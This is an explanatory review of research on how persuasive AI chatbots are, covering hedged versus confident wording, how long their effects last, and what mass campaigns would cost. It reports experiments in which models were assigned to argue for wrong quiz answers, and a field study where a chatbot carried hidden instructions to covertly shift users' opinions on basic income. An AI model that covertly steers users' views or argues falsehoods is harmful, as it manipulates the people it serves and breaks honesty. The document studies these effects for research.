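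Hedges can convey information as well as tone. When the chatbot says "I'm not certain", Marta learns something about its evidence and has good reason to give the figure less weight. If hedged messages persuade less, people may be responding sensibly to that information rather than to the tone.

### How model-written arguments read

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared counterarguments from the forum's users with those from three language models. The models' texts expressed more emotion, especially trust and anticipation, and matched the style of the original post more closely than the human replies did. They were also closer to what a textbook would recommend, with justified claims, a positive tone and explicit respect for the other side.

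The models' writing also had a less varied vocabulary by one common measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" are repeated, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean a limited vocabulary.

Readers seem to like this style. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), which used discussions from the same forum, paid raters found AI replies more agreeable than human comments that had changed someone's mind, and overwhelmingly preferred them. But people can prefer a reply without being persuaded by it, and one of the models was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

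In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) analysed the rhetoric of ChatGPT's arguments on ethical subjects and surveyed 62 people before and after they encountered them. The texts were coherent but formulaic, with the same overall structure each time. Participants often accepted the benefits that ChatGPT described, but their ethical concerns tended to persist or even grow. The formulaic style may explain this, but so may the arguments themselves or the time people had spent thinking about an ethical problem.

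### Harder to read, but no less persuasive

In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as human writers. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analysed the arguments, which were about 250 words long, and found that the model's were harder to read, at a US school grade of 13.3 compared with 12.2 for the human ones. This is unexpected given earlier research on human writing, which generally found that easier texts persuade better.

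These grades come from the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The passage "The school shut its road to cars. Injuries fell by a third." averages 6 words per sentence and 1.17 syllables per word, which gives a grade of about 0.5. "Following the prohibition of vehicular traffic on the road adjoining the school, injuries decreased by one third" makes the same claims in one sentence of 17 words, with 1.82 syllables per word and a grade of about 12.6.

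The word counts that Carrasco-Farré reports are all multiples of three, probably because each argument appears in the data three times, once for each reader. If so, the sample contains about a third as many different texts as it seems to, though a gap of 1.1 grades would still be clear. The model also used more moral language, such as "suffering" and "dignity", but the overall emotional tone was almost identical.

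Carrasco-Farré suggests that complexity may engage readers, or that readers may take the effort a text demands as a sign that it has substance. Alternatively, the complexity may have made the model's text less persuasive, and its moral language may have made up the difference. The equal results are consistent with all of these explanations, and Carrasco-Farré does not claim that either feature caused any persuasion.

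The formula is also a crude measure of effort. It counts syllables and words, so it would rate a careful explanation in long sentences as harder to read than a cryptic remark in short ones. The human arguments were already at grade 12, so both kinds of text were fairly demanding, and comparing them provides little evidence about whether a simple version would have done better.

### A quiz with money on both sides

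The best-known case for confident wording comes from Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and made 888 of them quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

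For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

| Persuader in the quiz by Liu and colleagues | Argued for | Quiz takers chose that answer | Quiz takers were correct | Change from working alone |
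|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Correct answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Humans | Correct answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |
| Humans | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |

The last column is the most informative because people working alone already got 70.2% right, so many of those who "followed" a truthful persuader would have chosen that answer anyway. By this measure, Claude's effect was about one and a half times that of human persuaders when arguing for the truth and about twice theirs when arguing for a falsehood.

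(With two possible answers, following a truthful persuader and being correct should be the same thing, so the first two percentages in each of the top rows ought to match. The main text gives no reason for the gap, but Claude led on both measures.)

A second study tested another model, DeepSeek v3. The model misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first study had (34.7% compared with 28.2%), but it was not clearly more persuasive than they were when it argued for correct answers. This comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

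Human persuaders typed an average of 14 words per question, even though they were offered money, while Claude wrote 70. Claude's text was at about a grade 8 reading level and the humans' at grade 3.5, partly because Claude wrote full sentences and the humans typed quick chat messages. Most adults can still read grade 8 text easily, so the greater complexity of Claude's writing hardly conflicts with the idea that text persuades better when it is easy to read.

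### Why Claude's lead shrank

Claude's advantage was largest at the start. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, but its rate then fell by about 1 point per question while the humans' stayed level. By the tenth question, the lead was down to roughly

13 − (9 × 1.0) = 4 percentage points

DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so by the end it had no lead at all.

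Most of the decline came from questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer. People also became warier of the AI after recognising that it was wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% after. People who know more are harder to mislead in general, but if that alone explained the drop, compliance with human persuaders would have fallen by a similar amount. It barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

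Style may also have contributed. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrasing and rhetorical habits, and it found 5.3 instances per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for the humans. Quiz takers may have started to recognise these patterns as a sales pitch. But longer texts leave more room for repetition, and the researchers did not vary how repetitive the texts were.

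### What "definitely" may have contributed

Liu and colleagues counted *hedges*, which express caution ("maybe"), *boosters*, which intensify a statement ("deeply"), and *maximizers*, which intensify it as far as possible ("completely", "absolutely"). Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than the human persuaders but more maximizers.

To estimate how much of Claude's lead each feature could explain, they used *mediation analysis*, which multiplies two numbers:

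part explained = (how much more of the feature Claude used) × (how much compliance rose with each unit of it)

For maximizers alone, this gives 0.15 × 10.40, or about 1.6 points. When the researchers analysed five features together, the figure was 1.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7). Maximizers were the only feature with a statistically clear contribution, so the researchers suggest that Claude's advantage may be related to how readily it makes extremely confident claims. People often assume a confident speaker is knowledgeable, at least until the speaker turns out to be wrong, which would also fit the falling compliance.

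But Claude's lead in that analysis was 7.9 points, so maximizers explain less than a fifth of it. The estimate for the number of words was 4.8 points, more than three times the estimate for maximizers, but it was very imprecise, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9, and so is not statistically clear. Claude may therefore have won mostly by writing more, as the claim counts in later experiments would suggest.

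Even the 1.4 points may not reflect confidence. A word list counts "absolutely" the same way in "It is absolutely the second answer" and "Absolutely, good thinking!", but a persuader is more likely to write the latter when the quiz taker has already agreed. In that case, the word would be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts ignore context and that maximizers may stand in for something they did not measure.

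DeepSeek is a further reason for caution. It used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

### The reply from the expert contest

Sounding more certain does not seem to explain why AI beat debaters and canvassers, at least as measured by its wording. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead.

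This rules out intensifying words as the explanation for the AI's lead in that contest. Such words could still have an effect, since the AI might have won by more if it had used them.

The two studies differ in several ways that could account for the conflict:

| | Quiz by Liu and colleagues | Contest by Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Questions with a correct answer | UK policy |
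| AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 | Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Instructions | Steer people to an assigned answer | Persuade by supplying information |
| Human persuaders | Paid survey participants | Laypeople, elite debaters and canvassers |
| AI's text | 70 words per question | 294 words per message |

The effect of confident wording probably depends partly on the task. A quiz taker who has no idea of the answer and sees only a few lines of chat has little to go on except how sure the other person sounds. Confidence is a reasonable clue in a quiz because some people do know the answer. It is a poorer clue to whether a policy is wise, since people on both sides of a policy debate tend to sound sure.

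The models and their instructions matter too. A model that has to supply facts may use "absolutely" less often. The human participants also differed, and debaters may be more emphatic than survey-takers who type 14 words. These differences could explain why the AI used more maximizers than people in one study and fewer in the other, whatever effect the words themselves have. The conflicting results illustrate why Hölbling and colleagues argue in their meta-analysis that researchers should ask how the model, the design of the communication and the task work together, instead of asking whether AI or humans persuade better.

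The measure used in both studies can miss confident wording. "Injuries fell by a third" is a confident statement, but it contains no maximizer, booster or hedge. An AI that states one fact after another in this way would score low on intensifying words and still sound sure of itself. The only result the two studies share is that AI hedged less than people did. Hedging did not predict compliance in the quiz, however, so less hedging is not an obvious explanation either.

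### Assigning the wording at random

More text analysis will not resolve this, because a persuader's wording is tied to the rest of the conversation. People write more confidently when they have better evidence. They also become more emphatic with someone who is nearly convinced and more cautious with someone who objects. A text with more long words often contains more explanation and more claims as well. Statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these factors only if researchers have measured all of them well.

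Assigning the wording at random breaks these links, because the version a person reads then doesn't depend on the evidence or the listener. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment with 304 Americans. Each participant rated 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read one AI response to each statement and rated the statement again.

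The responses varied in detail and tone. Detailed ones contained at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. Each came in three tones. The researchers started with a plain version, then had a language model add either hedges ("I'm not sure") or emphatic phrases ("undoubtedly") without changing the underlying content.

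They measured *belief shift*, which is how far a rating moved towards the AI's side, and *belief switch*, which is whether the rating crossed the midpoint. If Marta goes from 20 to 45 after a message in favour of closing the road, she has shifted by 25 points but not switched. If she goes from 45 to 55, she has shifted by only 10 points but has switched.

| Tone in the experiment by Wu and colleagues | Average shift towards the AI | Moved away from the AI |
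|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% of trials |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 17.6% of trials |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 17.5% of trials |

Plain responses produced the largest average shift. They also made people more likely to switch sides than hedged responses did, but emphatic responses were not detectably better than hedged ones at getting people to switch. Extra detail increased both shifts and switches, adding an estimated 3.7 points to the average shift among hedged responses.

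The evidence that hedging weakens a message is stronger than the evidence that emphasis does. The gap between plain and emphatic responses was half the gap between plain and hedged ones, and the researchers tested plain and emphatic responses only against hedged ones, not against each other. Some hedges also made the answer itself less certain. One hedged response said of the 2016 Olympics that the AI believed the location "might be Rio de Janeiro", which gives a reader less reason to change their answer than a flat statement would.

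This experiment may help to reconcile the other two. The AI in the expert contest used few hedges and few intensifying words, which is roughly the plain tone that worked best here. Models may write this way without special instructions, since Wu and colleagues noticed that their model's responses contained no hedges by default. But their participants read single messages, not conversations, and 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI. People who distrust AI might react differently to messages without hedges.

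### Emotional wording and the trouble with instructions

There is less evidence that emotional tone matters. In the first quiz study, people complied more with persuaders whose messages were more positive, but Claude's messages were no more positive than the humans', so positivity cannot explain Claude's lead. Genç and colleagues randomly assigned emotional or rational language in donation chats and found no detectable difference in giving.

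*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) tested chatbot tone on a travel-planning service rather than in a paid survey. Some users got a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic, others got one instructed to be neutral, and a control group got one with no instructions about tone. Users wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic chatbot. But the enthusiastic and neutral versions both made users more likely to subscribe than the control version did, so the gain did not require enthusiasm.

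The instructions may have changed more than the tone. A model told to sound neutral may also give longer answers, leave out some suggestions or compare more options, and any of these could affect whether someone subscribes. The donation chats have the same problem, because the optimistic and pessimistic chatbots differed in content as well as mood. Wu and colleagues largely avoided it by rewriting finished responses. That is harder in a live conversation, because a person may ask a different question after an emphatic reply than after a hedged one, and the two conversations would then contain different claims.

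## How long the effects last

Most of the experiments on facts and wording measured attitudes within minutes of the conversation. A campaign needs the change to last until people vote, so some researchers have questioned their participants again weeks or months later. The usual summary is *retention*, the share of the immediate effect that is still present at the follow-up:

retention = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

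If people are 10 percentage points more favourable than a control group right after a conversation and 4 points more favourable a month later, retention is 40%. Like the treatment effect, retention is an average, so everyone may have kept 40% of their change, or 40% of people may have kept all of it and the rest none.

### How follow-ups can mislead

Some participants never answer the follow-up survey, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose talking to an AI moves half the participants by 16 percentage points and the other half by 4, an average of 10. Only the first half answer the follow-up, and by then their change has shrunk to 8 points. Comparing 8 with 10 suggests that 80% of the effect lasted, but these people kept only 50% of their original change. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating the immediate effect from the same people who answered the follow-up,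 but they still won't know how much of the change lasted in everyone else.

People may also repeat their earlier answers to appear consistent. Suppose the chatbot raised Marta's rating of the road closure from 45 to 60. When the same researchers send her the same statements a month later, she may remember her last answer and repeat it, even if the argument no longer convinces her. The questionnaire may also remind her of the chat, including the point about the narrow pavement. A control group cannot correct for either problem, because its members have no persuasive chat to remember.

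A control group corrects for changes that would have happened anyway, such as *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high first ratings to be followed by lower ones. To rule this out, *Just the Facts* (2026), a replication of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, included a control group that chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs.

Retention is also hard to measure precisely. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a conversation with AI raised people's general readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both immediately and after 14 days. But the 95% confidence interval for the change between the two measurements ran from about −0.09 to 0.09, so nearly half the effect could have disappeared.

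*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a smaller experiment, compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one in about 50 people. On an index of how far moral judgements moved in the intended direction, the gap between the two was 0.107 immediately and 0.128 two weeks later, so retention was above 100%. The effect probably did not grow over time. With so few people, chance could easily produce that increase or hide a decline.

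### From one week to two months

An early test by OpenAI gave little sign of lasting influence. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), spoken conversations with the model had an effect of only 0.8% on hypothetical party preferences a week later.

Velez and colleagues found that more of the effect persisted in an experiment they ran alongside their eight-week study. They paid participants to discuss social media with the everyday chatbot, which either presented social media favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD immediately, and 0.101 SD (60%) of that shift remained three weeks later.

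In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In a set of conversations on ten policy issues, 36% of the effect remained, and in a set covering a much wider range of issues, 42% did. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on Lin and colleagues' election experiments, reports that roughly one-third of the effect remained after a month.

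Chen and colleagues followed people for five weeks after a chat about university fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, so about 57% of it remained. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points, so about 56% remained. Both percentages may be slightly off, because the immediate effects include all 5,198 participants, but only 3,412 answered the second survey.

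None of these results rules out the possibility that participants wanted to appear consistent. Walter (2025) dealt with that problem in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* by disguising the follow-up. In the original experiment, 811 Americans with a view on US support for Ukraine talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version of the chatbot tried to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale, while the other discussed the subject and tried to leave their opinions unchanged. The persuasive version brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the neutral one did.

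Walter later invited the same people to a survey that looked unrelated. It came from a different researcher account, had a new layout and colour scheme, and included the question about Ukraine among filler questions. About 70% took part, after 29 days on average, and the effect was still statistically significant. The immediate effect had been almost the same among those who returned as in the whole sample, so the returning participants were not simply the people whom the chatbot had moved most. This is good evidence that consistency does not fully explain why the effect lasted. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the effect fades, since an effect can shrink a great deal and remain statistically significant.

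Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a longer follow-up, at two months, in their 2024 conspiracy experiment and concluded that the dialogues had durably reduced belief. Later experiments have confirmed the immediate effect. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

Evidence is mixed on whether debunking one conspiracy theory protects people against the next. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, a debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theory about the event by about 7 points out of 100, compared with an unrelated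 chat.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. People who had taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this event would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). It did lower general conspiracy beliefs by 3.3 points, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = .044), and there were signs that the debunking had influenced who returned for the follow-up. These follow-ups measured beliefs other than those the conversations had addressed, so they do not show how much of the original change lasted.

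### The expert contest, five to ten months later

The longest follow-up was of the contest with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone whom an AI or a human had tried to persuade, along with the control group. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, answered the questions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, with a median of 10 months.

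| Effect on attitudes in the contest by Hackenburg and colleagues | Immediately | At follow-up (95% confidence interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Both columns of effects come from the same conversations, which avoids the error in the invented example above. Most of the AI's effect had faded, but the rest was distinguishable from zero, while the humans' remaining effect was not. The AI was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4).

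Dropout probably doesn't explain that lead. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and the lead held when the researchers allowed for selective dropout. But unlike the original experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. The wish to appear consistent is also a weaker explanation after several months than after one, because few people will remember a rating they gave that long ago.

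About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 percentage points of the bonus to 1.4 (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

This result cannot show that the effect on giving faded faster than the effect on attitudes. If the AI's lead had shrunk to 14% of its original size, as its effect on attitudes did, it would have been

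14.7 × 0.14 ≈ 2.1 pp

which is well inside the interval. The charity also keeps the money from the first donation, whatever the donor thinks a few months later. Fading matters more when people still have to act later, as in the three-country vaccine trial, where most of the rise in intentions had gone within 45 days.

### Fast fading, then slow

The one-month and ten-month results do not fit a constant rate of decay. Suppose an effect loses the same share of its remaining size every month, as a radioactive substance does. Its *half-life*, the time it takes to halve, is then

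half-life = time since the conversation × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ retention)

For the 707-issue study, this gives

With 36% left after 1 month: 1 × 0.69 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.7 months

With 42% left after 1 month: 1 × 0.69 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.8 months

For the AI in the expert contest, it gives

With 14% left after 10 months: 10 × 0.69 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 3.5 months

If the AI's effect in the contest had kept shrinking to 42% of its size every month, only about 0.002 percentage points would have been left after ten months. The estimate at ten months was 1.9 percentage points, and sampling error alone can't explain the gap. Even the lower limit of that estimate, 0.4 percentage points, implies a half-life of about two months.

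| Conversations | Time to follow-up | Retention | Half-life if decay is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% | 4 weeks |
| Election candidates (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*) | 1 month | About a third | Just under 3 weeks |
| Up to 707 political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 3 to 3.5 weeks |
| University fees for immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% | 6 weeks |
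| Ten UK policies, AI only (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 10 months (median) | 14% | 15 weeks |

The effect therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. This could happen if most people soon return to their old view and a few keep the new one. Suppose one person in seven keeps the whole change permanently, while the others lose theirs with a half-life of two and a half weeks. About 40% of the average effect would remain after one month and 14% after ten months, close to the measured figures.

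Velez and colleagues found weak evidence that the effect of stealth persuasion fades quickly at first. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose chats had offered an opening for the arguments about basic income within a day of the final survey, 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 SD overall. But people who had recently raised such subjects may have differed from the rest in other ways.

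The table compares different people, subjects and models, which is a serious weakness. The one-month figures for the 707 issues come from GPT-4o, while the contest mostly used newer models that supplied many more facts. Those models may have produced longer-lasting changes from the start, in which case the decay need not have slowed. The five-week result shows how much retention can vary between studies at nearly the same interval. To measure how the effect decays over time, researchers would have to divide one sample at random and contact a different group after one week, one month, three months and ten months. Surveying the same people each time could itself prolong the change.

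### Whether attitudes formed with little thought fade faster

According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that people form without much scrutiny should fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues thought this might apply to the AI's effects, because its long messages arrived almost instantly and may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue back. People talking to a human debater could think of objections while they waited for each reply.

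The AI's effect nevertheless lasted at least as well as the humans', with 14% of it left compared with 5% of theirs. This counts against the idea that AI only overwhelms people for a few minutes and loses its lead once they have had time to think.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the theory, because the two retention figures are too imprecise to show that a larger share of the AI's effect lasted. If 14% of the humans' effect had also lasted, it would have been about 1.0 pp at follow-up, well within the interval of −1.1 to 1.9. The humans' true retention could even have been slightly higher than the AI's.

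It is also uncertain whether people thought less when they talked to the AI than when they talked to a human. The chat closed only after four minutes of inactivity, so they could take their time before answering the AI. Some people talking to a human may have looked at their phones while they waited for a reply. The AI also made far more claims, which may have compensated for any lack of scrutiny by giving people more to remember.

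Chen and colleagues' comparison of a chat with a video has a similar limit. People have to reply in a chat but not when watching a video. If replying makes them think harder, and harder thinking makes effects last longer, the chat's effect should have outlasted the video's, but retention was almost identical. However, the video told a teacher's personal story, which people may have remembered for reasons unrelated to how hard they had thought about the policy.

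Comparing the slowed-down AI from the contest with the ordinary AI would be a closer test, because both had the same task but the slowed-down one sent shorter messages and left people more time between them. If extra time to think makes attitudes last, the slowed-down version should have higher retention, even though its immediate effect was smaller. But its shorter messages also contained fewer claims, so a clean test would need to keep the claims the same and vary only the time people have to consider them.

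## From paid experiments to ordinary use

In most of these experiments, people talked to the AI because researchers paid them to. Outside an experiment, somebody has to start the conversation, the person has to stay long enough to hear an argument, and the argument must not discourage them from using the chatbot. Marta may use a chatbot every day for recipes and her daughter's homework without ever mentioning the road outside the school, and if a campaign's chatbot texts her about the road, she can delete the message.

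The effect on a whole population is therefore smaller than the effect on participants:

population effect = share of people who have the conversation × average effect on those people

A paid experiment measures only the average effect, because the researchers fix the share at 100%.

### An everyday chatbot with a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues measured both quantities in their eight-week field experiment. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot they had built. 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, and Democrats and regular voters made up a larger share of participants than of the electorate. The chatbot worked much like commercial ones, with web search and voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5.

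After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three randomly assigned groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue briefly against the person's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instructions.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Then, as part of the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

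Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. Both features should have made covert persuasion easier.

Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested economic questions to everyone's version of the chatbot. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks.

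| Result in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a yes-or-no item | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| 95% confidence interval for the yes-or-no item | −1.6 to 3.7 pp | 16.9 to 24.9 pp |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant in the researchers' preregistered one-sided test (p = .025), but they detected no effect in the seven weekly surveys during the experiment.

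### Why covert persuasion did so little

The obvious explanation is that 40% of the group never heard the arguments. If those people did not change at all, the average shift among the others was:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. If missing exposure explained the whole difference, the covert group would have shifted by about 0.60 × 0.36 ≈ 0.22 SD.

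Velez and colleagues made a similar correction but counted only people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Their instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives a corrected effect of 0.068 SD. The same correction gives 0.14 SD for people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, so the effect fading over time may explain some of the gap.

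A brief mention is also much weaker than a sustained argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in a typical open conversation. Someone who had asked for help with a budget read a sentence or two about basic income and then returned to the original task.

To test whether more mentions had a larger effect, the researchers used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift detectably more. This is a weak test, because the overall effect was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a doubling of it.

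The mentions were also concentrated among certain users. Basic income came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and the average person had about 65 conversations. If the mentions had been spread evenly, the share of people who encountered at least one would have been:

1 − 0.966⁶⁵ ≈ 89%

The actual figure of 60% means that some people came across the subject repeatedly and many never did. A campaign would probably have the same problem on a larger scale, because the people who discuss politics with a chatbot most often are likely to have the firmest opinions.

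### The risk of putting people off

A chatbot's owner could have it mention a subject more often or argue harder, but users might notice. In the field experiment, users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one (0.12 SD) and slightly more intent on persuading them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). The open chatbot seemed far more intent on persuasion than a neutral one (1.55 SD).

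These are stated intentions. The covert group did not use the chatbot detectably less during the eight weeks, but its members would have lost money by stopping. It is therefore uncertain whether real customers would leave. A company might also accept a small loss of goodwill if it cared enough about the outcome.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose that 1% of voters have the open conversation and that it has the same effect on them as in the field experiment:

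0.01 × 21 pp ≈ 0.2 pp

In an electorate of a million, about 2,100 people would switch sides on the question. If between a third and 57% of the effect remained about a month later, as in the earlier follow-ups, the number would fall to between 700 and 1,200.

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about basic income. In the experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, conversations raised the share of people intending to vote for a candidate by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 1% of voters would change the result by about 0.02 percentage points.

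The same arithmetic makes covert persuasion look more important than its tiny average effect. If half of all voters used a chatbot that shifted its users by 1 pp, the population would shift by 0.5 pp, more than twice the population effect of the open conversations. But that 1 pp is not distinguishable from zero, and both calculations err on the high side because the AI in the experiment always argued against the person's own opinion. A company or campaign promoting one side would often be talking to people who already agreed.

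### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 what a campaign would have to pay to persuade one voter with a chatbot, including the cost of getting that voter to talk to it:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance of persuading that person

The researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with an offer of $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. For comparison, they used unskippable YouTube video ads.

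| Method costed by Chen and colleagues | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, with unpaid conversations | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, with $1 per conversation | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, with people from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of one assumption. In the researchers' survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each had an effect of about 5 pp after five weeks. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of this effect in the real world and that the advertisement would keep only 1%. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median estimate was 14%. With the median, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 pp, and the cost per persuaded voter would be:

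$0.05 ÷ 0.007 ≈ $7

The advertisement is cheaper than every version of the chatbot if it keeps more than about 2% of its effect. Chen and colleagues call their treatment of advertisements conservative. They also acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect, because people from Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people from Meta did.

The field experiment gives another reason to doubt results from Prolific. In a trial on Prolific, a single conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among the emailed voters. That is a large drop, although the two groups differed in more than how the researchers recruited them.

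However, newer models are more persuasive than those Chen and colleagues tested. If the effect doubled and nothing else changed, the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would halve.

Reach is a separate limit. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Per person who saw the advertisement, the expected effect was:

(73 ÷ 8,253) × 5 pp ≈ 0.04 pp

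This is about the same as the 0.05 pp assumed for each viewer of the YouTube advertisement. The chatbot was supposedly 100 times as persuasive, but fewer than 1% of the people who saw the invitation accepted it.

### Whether exposure will stay scarce

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* and Simon both argue that mass persuasion depends more on reaching people than on how persuasive the message is, and these figures support that argument. AI's lead over expert persuaders would matter little if hardly anyone listened to either. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, which would make lasting changes in public opinion difficult.

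In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, Tadepalli reasons, its effects should be visible by now. This is good evidence against enormous effects but weak evidence against small ones, because nobody could detect a shift of 0.2 percentage points in an election result or an opinion poll.

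Exposure may not stay scarce, since voters don't have to start the conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), American campaigns are experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. A text reaches people who would never open a political chatbot. They can still ignore it, so the important figure is how many reply and keep replying.

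Campaigns can also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, said candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines led the team that built a system called CampSight, and so has an interest in this being true. But influencing chatbots' answers avoids the main weakness of covert persuasion, because the voter has asked about the candidate and wants to read the answer.

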